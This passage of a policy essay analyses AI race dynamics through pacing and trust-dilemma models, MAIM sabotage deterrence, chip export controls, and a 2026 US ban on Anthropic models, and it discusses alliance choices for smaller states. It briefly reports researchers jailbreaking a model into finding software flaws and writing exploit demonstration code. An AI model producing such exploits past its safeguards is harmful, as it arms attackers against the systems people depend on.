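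Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profits at the rate e^(αA − βB). The parameter α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress, and β, which is smaller, measures how much it loses from its rival's. Firms discount future profits at a rate r.

Under what Fudenberg and Koh call the "pacing profile", firms behave as follows:

- A firm that is behind races until it catches up.
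- A firm that is ahead and exactly on the threshold can move at speed g, which keeps it there. If it is above the threshold, it can pause until either the threshold or its rival catches up. It may race a little further first, and in some cases it never stops.
- Firms that are level race while they are below the threshold and move at speed g once they reach it. If they are somewhat above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would cost too much.

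A leader that slows down under these rules gives up its lead, so this kind of pacing would not lock in Anthropic's position.

Whether self-interest sustains the arrangement depends on the "effective hazard" h, the constant rate of disaster at which racing from the threshold would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk. The lower cutoff, (1 − g)(α − β), is how much faster profits grow when both firms race than when both pace. If h is below it, the extra growth outweighs the danger and permanent joint pacing breaks down. The upper cutoff, (1 − g)α, is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down alone. If h is above it, a leader gains from slowing down at least briefly even if its rival never does, so racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. Between the cutoffs, both racing and pacing are equilibria, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other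 to do.

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle case with α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, which put the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1, and an effective hazard of h = 0.9. When two firms are level and on the threshold, pacing forever is worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/2.5 = 0.40 times each firm's current profit rate. Racing forever is worth 1/(r − (α − β) + h) = 1/2.9 = 0.345 times that rate, so both firms are better off pacing.

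Now suppose that one firm is on the threshold with a capability of 0.2 and its rival has 0.1. If the leader slows to speed g, the rival catches up after 0.1/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time. What the leader gets depends on what the rival does next:

| What happens | Value to the leader |
|---|---|
| The leader slows down, and both pace once they are level | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
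| The leader slows down, but the rival keeps racing and the leader starts racing again | 0.340 |

Slowing down against a rival that never stops is a mistake, but the leader loses little by it. With these numbers, the leader does better by slowing down than by racing if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will also slow down after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh chose the values for illustration, so the 17% is not an estimate for real companies. The example shows that a modest amount of trust can be enough to justify slowing down when the shared danger is large.

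The arrangement breaks down if the danger is too low. At an effective hazard of 0.4, racing is worth 1/2.4 = 0.417, more than the 0.40 from pacing, so a firm does better by racing whatever its rival does. As in Han and colleagues' model, that danger could still be far too large for everyone outside the race. Pacing also fails if it starts too late, because once capabilities are far above the threshold, the firms would rather accept the risk than wait for safety to catch up.

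Secrecy also makes pacing harder to sustain. Suppose that each firm sees its rival's progress only when the rival deploys a model, some time after building it. In the middle case, with a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other values unchanged, pacing then survives only if the delay is shorter than about 0.61 units of time. At that limit, when the rival's response reached the market, a firm that cheated would be earning 84% more than if it had paced. This makes outside inspection valuable to the companies themselves. On 16 November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company.

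### A third, state-backed competitor

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, but they model only two players, so any claim about what a third would do is an inference.

The danger in the model depends only on whoever is furthest ahead. If a third competitor passed the threshold and kept going, the two firms could no longer prevent a disaster by holding back, and they would probably start racing again. How soon this happened would depend on how far behind the competitor started. With g = 0.5, a competitor half a unit below the threshold would reach it in one unit of time. The two firms would still gain by pacing until then if the competitor took no customers from them. If it did take customers, they would be more like the leader in the example, who loses by slowing down for a rival that never stops.

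State backing could make a competitor harder to restrain, since a government may keep paying for a programme that makes no profit and may care more about power than revenue. But a government also has to deal with the harm a disaster does to its citizens, and Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing is easier to sustain when players take losses to society into account.

The pacing model implies that a coalition of smaller states could catch up without adding to the danger, provided that it stopped at the threshold. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, the leader becomes less careful as soon as a strong new runner-up gets close. The results differ because firms in the pacing model can watch each other and respond. The coalition's competitors would need to see that it had stopped, and its member governments might refuse to let them check if they regard their AI programme as a matter of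 national security.

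## Rivalry between the United States and China

The United States and China also face a security dilemma, because neither can be sure that what the other builds is only for defence. For example, the American government might buy a large cluster of chips to defend its computer networks, but the same chips could train a model that attacks Chinese networks. Chinese officials couldn't rule this out, so they would build a cluster of their own, and American officials would take that as proof that their original purchase was justified.

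AI may make this dilemma worse than missiles did. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which is stronger, and in a crisis each could expect to win.

### Two games

Whether two states can escape such a rivalry depends on which outcome each likes best. Suppose each can either race to superintelligence or hold back. Two standard games describe this choice, and they differ only in the order of the top two outcomes. Higher numbers are better for the given state.

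| Outcome for one state | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 4 |
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is best whatever the other state does. A state that races gets a payoff of 4 instead of 3 if the other holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if the other races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. Promises to hold back don't help, because each state would gain by breaking its promise even if it were certain the other would keep its own.

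In the trust dilemma, a state prefers to hold back if the other does, but prefers to race if the other races. Its best choice depends on p, the probability that the other will hold back. Holding back is worth 4 if the other state also holds back and 0 if it races, for an average of 4p. Racing is worth 3 if the other holds back and 2 if it races, for an average of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore at least as good as racing when p is two-thirds or more. A state that is only 60% confident that the other will hold back should race, since racing is worth 2.6 on average and holding back 2.4.

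In a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement needs penalties large enough to change the payoffs, but in a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each state to see what the other is doing.

### The case for racing

According to *Against racing to AGI*, the argument that a state should race to build AGI rests on four beliefs: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's safety depends heavily on who that is, and that a rival is already racing or probably will. In 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

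People can support racing to build superintelligence without believing that it is safe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) oppose racing in *The Manhattan Trap*, but give an example of how a frightened government might reason. The government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it holds back, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. If the government considers these two outcomes equally bad, it will race, even though it knows that racing might end in human extinction.

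Some also argue that speed helps safety, because researchers can learn more about controlling advanced AI once they have it to study and can use it to do some of the research. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on safety. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which a leader that is further ahead takes more precautions.

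### Replies to the case for racing

Katzke and Futerman accept that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and argue that this is exactly why racing is so dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival that saw such an advantage coming would have good reason to attack the data centres first. The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways:

- Its rivals don't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they aren't racing, and the United States has no reason to race either.
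- It keeps the project secret, which is unlikely for something that needs so many chips and so much electricity.
- Its rivals expect to win. But then the race is close, and there is no comfortable lead to spend on safety.

A decisive advantage would also require a very rapid jump in capability, leaving little time to learn how to control the system. Whoever controlled a system that could defeat foreign armies could also use it against their own country's courts and legislature, so an American victory might not protect American democracy.

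Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivalry is a trust dilemma, with payoffs of 10 if both hold back, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will. The threshold is low because the payoff for mutual restraint is much higher than the payoff for racing alone. A government that trusted its engineers to keep control and didn't expect an attack might rank racing alone first, and would then face a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give reasons to think such a government would be wrong, but being wrong wouldn't stop it from racing.

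In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma in the table and change three of its payoffs. They lower the payoff for mutual racing from 2 to 1 because a race is dangerous. If AI develops twice as fast, for instance, researchers have half as long to use each generation of models for safety work. They lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3 because the leader may not gain a decisive advantage. A state at "capability level" 30 might dominate one at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29, and a rival that has fallen behind may be able to steal the leading model. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation.

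The result is a trust dilemma in which a state does better by holding back if the other is at least one-third likely to do the same. Only the order of the payoffs is meant to be meaningful, so none of these thresholds is an estimate. The final step also relies on a strong assumption, since holding back together is worth much more only if the states can check on each other and punish cheating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to.

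### How bad a disaster has to look

Roussel and colleagues calculate how much a selfish state would have to fear a disaster before it paused. In their two-state model, pausing means taking full precautions, so a state that pauses can still win. A racing state that wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a disaster −C, where W is the winner's advantage and C is the harm from losing control.

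Take two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race (W = 1), with little uncertainty about how capability translates into victory. Each wins half the time if both make the same choice, but a state that races alone wins 82% of the time. The model's formulas then give three cases:

- If C is below about 1.6, racing is best whatever the other state does.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma.
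- If C is above 8.9, pausing is best whatever the other state does.

When C is 4, for example, a state should pause if it thinks the other is at least 31% likely to pause too. If winning matters less (W = 0.7), the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. If the uncertainty doubles instead, they fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because racing then gives a smaller advantage.

The outcome changes when one state is clearly ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of races in which both states made the same choice. The leader would then pause whenever its rival did, however small C was, but the rival would match a pause by the leader only if C were above about 3.6. At C = 3, the leader pauses and the rival races, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". If the United States is ahead, China might therefore not match an American pause unless Chinese leaders feared a disaster more than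 American leaders would need to fear one to pause.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments see C as rising, which makes a joint pause more plausible. Their evidence for this is weaker than their mathematics. They cite open letters, polls of Americans and an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in 2023. The polls can't show what Chinese leaders fear, and President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

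Rendall and colleagues also reject racing, because the United States might lose the race, start a war or lose control of its own AI. But they are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine either leading power bombing a nuclear-armed state over its AI. Rendall and colleagues worry more about accidental war, because a race would speed up the automation of military decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating even nuclear launches.

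They doubt that Aschenbrenner's plan would work, since it assumes that the United States would use its lead for safety, and the Trump administration has shown little interest in that. They would prefer states to share safety research, even without a treaty, because no state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about its permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

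### Is China racing?

The belief that a rival is racing is the easiest of the four to compare with public evidence. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which Rendall and colleagues quote, describes the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance as "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

According to Transformer, which draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Companies have since used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants strict limits on chip sales so that China won't build powerful AI first, while Nvidia says that America wins by selling its technology to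 the world.

A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, so evidence from China matters more. Much of it supports Ó hÉigeartaigh. The AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, is about spreading AI through the economy and mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a state-led push for AGI would probably need. Chan's testimony to Congress supports the same view.

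In 2017, the Chinese government announced that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said that they want to build AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. A secret state programme might not appear in any published plan.

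On balance, China seems to be seeking strength in AI generally more than racing towards superintelligence. That could change if its leaders became convinced that the United States was racing towards it. At a conference in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the racing language of the American AI Action Plan made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China. In a trust dilemma, such language can cause the race it describes by making each side think the other is less likely to hold back.

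### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect that neither leading power would let the other pull decisively ahead. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. Under MAIM, rivals would sabotage any state that made an aggressive bid for dominance through AI, using methods from covert hacking to missile strikes on data centres, and this threat would deter states from trying. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading powers are already in this position. Less than two months earlier, Wang had taken out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War".

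Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the prediction into three steps, assuming that the United States is ahead:

- China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70% likely).
- If so, China carries out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

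Multiplying these percentages gives about 25%. They are personal judgements, but they show how a plausible chain of events can still be unlikely as a whole. For instance, China might prefer to copy American models, because that could keep it close enough behind to make sabotage unnecessary.

Critics doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, since a state can see missiles coming and knows it must respond. A breakthrough inside a data centre is much harder to see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also focuses on poor visibility. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, an AI safety institute in California, adds that the proposed red lines are unclear and that states couldn't monitor them. If AI began to improve itself, the decisive stage might last only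 days or weeks.

Researchers at RAND warn that a state acting on bad intelligence might attack too early. They also note that a state threatened with attack has little reason to give in, because giving in would mean losing its AI programme, which is about what it would lose in an attack.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that there is a usable red line, the point at which AI systems develop their successors with no human involvement. They say that most projections put months or years between that point and superintelligence, and that inspections could support earlier red lines. A threat can also work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be.

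Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the risk of escalation comes from superintelligence itself and would exist without MAIM. They think talks and an agreed series of steps, from mild sabotage to severe, would make the risk easier to manage. They answer the objection about costs by saying that sabotage can be useful without stopping a determined rival, because defending against it would take money and time away from research. This is a much weaker claim than that the threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying.

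The arrangement also depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and security loose enough for foreign spies to monitor the work. But loose security would also make the model easier to steal. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if companies tightened security, missiles might be the only threat left. Better algorithms could eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, so sabotage would only delay AI projects. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

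Smaller states would also be at risk, since any data centres they hosted for a leading power would be targets. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Russia, which has nuclear weapons but a weak AI industry, might consider preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading powers' AI models.

### Chip controls

The American government already has a less violent way to slow its rival. In October 2022, it restricted the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration increasingly saw these controls as a way to keep China from reaching AGI first.

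The Trump administration relaxed US controls on chip exports to China. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the anger of national security experts when the administration allowed Nvidia to resume sales of the H20 chip to China. The administration later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Rendall and colleagues see the looser controls as a sign that the United States hasn't consistently been racing either.

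China has responded partly by trying to rely less on American chips. In 2025, the Chinese government summoned Nvidia to explain a suspected hidden capability in its chips, which the company denied building. UTS (2025) expected China to go on to ban the chips from government and defence purchasing and push harder for self-sufficiency. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which tighter American controls drive China to look for leverage elsewhere, possibly in the Taiwan Strait.

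If chip controls made China more hostile, that hostility could cancel out the safety benefit of a bigger American lead. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, if the controls doubled both the American lead and China's enmity, the leader would be no more careful than before.

Chinese companies had also legally avoided the controls by using Nvidia chips in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, advanced AI chips now need a licence if they are used in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule therefore also restricts what data centres in smaller states can sell and to whom.

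It is too early to measure the effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources saying that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. If other Chinese developers also slowed down, smaller states that rely on free Chinese models would fall further behind the most advanced American models.

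## How smaller states lost access to American models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using two of its AI models, extending export controls from chips to models. The order made no exception for allies.

### From a partner programme to a ban

In April, Anthropic had begun sharing Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company considered it too risky for general release. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems before attackers found the same flaws. The first members were American, and the EU waited about two months for access, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Less than two weeks before the ban, Anthropic announced it was extending access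 to governments and institutions in fifteen countries, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues recount.

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced that the company would switch off both models for every customer, including Americans. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

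The government was worried about a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives David Sacks's account of the government's case. Sacks, who had since left the White House, said the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused either to fix it or to withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior official who told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

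Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could also write the same demonstration code. If so, the ban denied attackers little that they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but the company says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, agreed that Fable's safeguards were extremely strong.

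The government and Anthropic were already in court over the company's limits on military use of its models, so some observers suspected a political motive. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking ability. But two weeks later the government also asked OpenAI to hold back a model, which suggests that the security concern was more than a pretext.

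### How access returned

On 26 June, the department let more than 100 companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to The Business Times' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to ‘trusted’ US organizations* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that all were American. According to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), the exemption also covered the organizations' foreign employees and Anthropic's. A French engineer at one of the listed companies could therefore use the model before the French government could.

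The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, although it also blocks more harmless requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models and significant compute for testing and research. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still working with the government on access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners.

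OpenAI faced a milder restriction. On 26 June, it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, 20 according to a report cited by The Stack, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI says in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did this at the government's request. It objects to making such a process permanent, partly because the process keeps the best tools from "global partners who need them". OpenAI released the models publicly on 9 July, after further government testing. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) attributes the timing to the administration's approval, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

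### Why the ban covered allies

The Commerce Department acted through an "is informed" letter. Under US export rules, its Bureau of Industry and Security can use such a letter to tell a company privately that certain transactions now require a licence, without publishing a draft rule or inviting comments. The bureau had already used these letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

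Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal basis. One regulation that the department cited concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, but the letter applied to all foreign nationals, meaning anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States. It also relied on the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The same restriction therefore applied to a British researcher visiting San Francisco, a British researcher in London and an intelligence officer in Moscow.

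Diplomats had no formal chance to object. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their approval. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that this letter had not gone through interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026). AI Frontiers suggests another explanation for why the ban was so broad, which is that the government may have wanted Fable off the market for everyone and used export law as a convenient tool. If so, the ban wasn't aimed at allies, although they lost access.

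The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it could not keep serving Americans while cutting off foreigners. A billing address doesn't show a customer's nationality. Many requests also come through other companies' software, so Anthropic may never deal directly with the person using its model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised businesses to trace every tool that could call the two models and check whether foreign staff could use it.

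It isn't clear that export law covers this kind of access. Someone who uses Fable sends a request and receives an answer, but never gets the model's parameters. The bureau had treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. In January, the House passed a bill to extend those rules to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if they clearly applied already. The government could reply that foreign companies can copy some of a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but Kessler told Congress in July that the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

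### What governments said and what they paid for

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while the ban was in force. President Emmanuel Macron thought it was good that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Macron warned that nobody would buy American AI if someone could switch it off overnight. Britain asked for an exemption and the United States refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

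Officials from several countries discussed with the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, a "trusted partners" scheme that would have given chosen countries or companies access to advanced American models. The scheme remained an idea. *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* (Stargardter, 2026) reports that the G7 leaders' joint statement asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs.

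Governments offered little new money in response to the ban. Macron promised more funding for the French AI industry but did not say how much. The European Commission had a plan that targeted €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centres, cloud computing, AI and open-source software. However, it had published the plan on 3 June, nine days before the ban, and had not confirmed how to finance it, according to Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Canada's national AI strategy, which promised "new alliances among like-minded countries", also came out before the ban. The Commission and Canada were already worried about depending on foreign technology, and neither plan was a response to losing Fable.

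None of this meets the three tests for seeking allies to keep pace. The governments at Evian mainly asked for access to American models, and they signed no agreement obliging anyone to provide it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling compute with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK, but the joint projects came later.

### Dependency or weakness

Abecassis and colleagues, whose blueprint for a joint AI project predates the ban, say middle powers face a choice between dependency and weakness. They can use foreign models and risk losing them, or do without and accept that others will have better tools.

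A government that uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in its power grid software may find more of them than it would with an older model, but an order from Washington could stop the work overnight. Nobody else can switch off an older model that the government runs itself, but attackers with a better model may find flaws that its engineers missed. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argued that Europe was "better off without these models" because their safeguards were inadequate. AI Frontiers disagrees because avoiding a model doesn't stop attackers from using it.

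Both risks grow as the best American models pull further ahead of the alternatives. Smaller states are then worse off without them, and are harmed more if they lose them after building public services around them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect that fast progress and a wide gap would also give the United States more reason and more power to restrict access.

### Does a short ban prove anything?

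The ban lasted less than three weeks and arguably proves little. A week into it, AI Frontiers judged that Europe was not much worse off. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Fable and still on sale, open-weight models were only months behind, and European public services did not yet rely heavily on American models. Some of the alarm also seems exaggerated. The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals had lost a model they were piloting, but Fable had been publicly available for only three days.

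AI Frontiers also predicted correctly that access would return, partly because the ban kept foreign employees of American AI companies from doing their jobs. But the letter of 26 June restored access only for listed American organisations and their foreign staff, not for foreign governments. A future ban that used such a list from the start would harm the United States much less, so it could last longer. The United States has cut off an ally for years before, when it ended nuclear cooperation with Britain in 1946.

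Substitutes may not always be available either. At the end of June, most foreign users could not access the newest models from either Anthropic or OpenAI. The older models were good enough for most work, but less so for defending computer networks against attackers with the latest tools.

### Who gets access now

Before the ban, an executive order of 2 June had called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. Companies would give the American government access up to 30 days before release and work with it to choose "trusted partners" for early access. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the order rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

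The White House went through the finished framework with selected companies on 4 August but decided not to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that nobody outside the process could tell whether foreign governments would qualify as trusted partners. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

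According to leaked details in Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models, the main fallback for smaller states, are exempt. During the review, companies would have to limit their own employees' access to the model, store it in a high-security environment and keep detailed logs. The government's tests of models' hacking ability are classified. Officials also told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited by Gizmodo. The pause leaves allies with less information about models they may want to use.

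Critics doubt that the framework is voluntary in practice. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that it works as a licensing system. Kessler's remark about "tools" in testimony supports this view, because it referred to companies that don't follow the executive order's process.

Foreign governments have since regained some access, though unevenly. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 after months of talks, but it didn't have the newer Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Britain's AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but not Mythos 5.1. It later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, so even a close ally's access can change from one version to the next.

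## Why a smaller state seeks allies, and what an alliance costs

A government that worries about losing access to foreign AI can build up its own strength or look for partners. Kenneth Waltz drew this distinction in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). When one state becomes dangerously strong, others try to balance it. They can do this internally, by building up their own economies and armed forces, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they rearmed against each other after the Second World War, or externally, by forming alliances, as France and Russia did against Germany in 1894.

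Few smaller states can afford to counter their rivals in frontier AI by building up their own capabilities. Most would need partners to keep pace, so they have to decide whom to join.

### Which side to join

Waltz held that states with a free choice "prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions", because the stronger one threatens them more. Snyder (1984) points out in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* that a newcomer may also turn the weaker coalition into the stronger one, so it can demand a large share of the gains. Joining the stronger side instead is called bandwagoning.

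Stephen Walt studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and concluded in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states align against threats rather than simply against power. How threatening a state looks depends on how strong it is, how close it is, how well it can attack and what it seems to intend. Western Europe sided with the United States in the Cold War, even though the Soviet Union was the weaker superpower, because Soviet troops were next door. Walt's work also suggests why America's allies might not be leaning towards China now, although China has much less compute and would be the natural partner if only power mattered.

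Very weak states are the main exception in balance-of-threat theory. They are more likely to join the side that threatens them, because they can do little to change the outcome and may suffer for resisting. But allying with the dominant power, Walt wrote in 1985, "means placing one's trust in its continued benevolence". States that share an enemy have their own reasons to keep their promises to each other, but a dominant state, Walt argued, has to make a sacrifice to show that it won't turn on a weaker partner. An American promise of access to AI models would therefore be more believable if breaking it hurt the United States, for example because American companies had billions of dollars' worth of chips on the partner's territory.

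### What the weaker ally gives up

In 1991, James Morrow described many alliances between unequal states as a trade in which the weaker one gets security and the stronger one gets autonomy, or more freedom to change the world as it wants. The weaker state might provide military bases or let its protector influence its foreign and domestic policies. Morrow tested the idea on 164 alliances formed between 1815 and 1965, and expected unequal alliances to outlast equal ones. One reason is that a base is just as useful to the stronger ally whether the host's army grows or shrinks, while any such change between equals forces them to divide the benefits again.

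Japan is a standard example. Under a 1960 treaty, the United States helps to defend Japan, and American forces use Japanese bases. Miyaoka, in *A Review of the Autonomy-Security Trade-off Model* (2022), finds that Morrow's model does not explain part of what happened next. Japan became a more useful ally without regaining much autonomy. Its military spending rose in most of the following decades, and it took on new duties, such as logistical support for American-led operations in the Indian Ocean. Yet the area of the American bases changed little between the mid-1970s and the mid-2010s, and since 1978 Japan has paid part of the cost of stationing the troops.

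If AI agreements follow this pattern, a government that accepts American rules for its data centres shouldn't expect those rules to loosen as its own AI industry grows, so the initial terms matter a great deal. *With or without you* (2025) argues that junior allies give up some autonomy for protection but still try to limit their dependence on the protector.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder describes two fears that every ally has to weigh, and credits Michael Mandelbaum with first naming them. One is abandonment, where an ally breaks its promises. The other is entrapment, where an ally drags a state into a conflict over interests it doesn't share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that firmly supports its ally gives the ally less reason to leave, but may embolden it to pick fights. A vague commitment gives the state more bargaining power, but the ally may start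 looking for a more reliable partner.

The state that needs the alliance more usually has to promise more. Before the First World War, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it tightened that alliance by increasing its own commitment. France had more bargaining power with Britain, so it could get a firmer British commitment instead.

The June ban makes the fear of abandonment in AI easy to understand, although the ban doesn't strictly meet Snyder's definition. Anthropic had offered foreign governments access to Mythos, but the American government had made them no promise. A smaller state that wants protection against another ban needs a commitment from Washington as well as a contract with a company.

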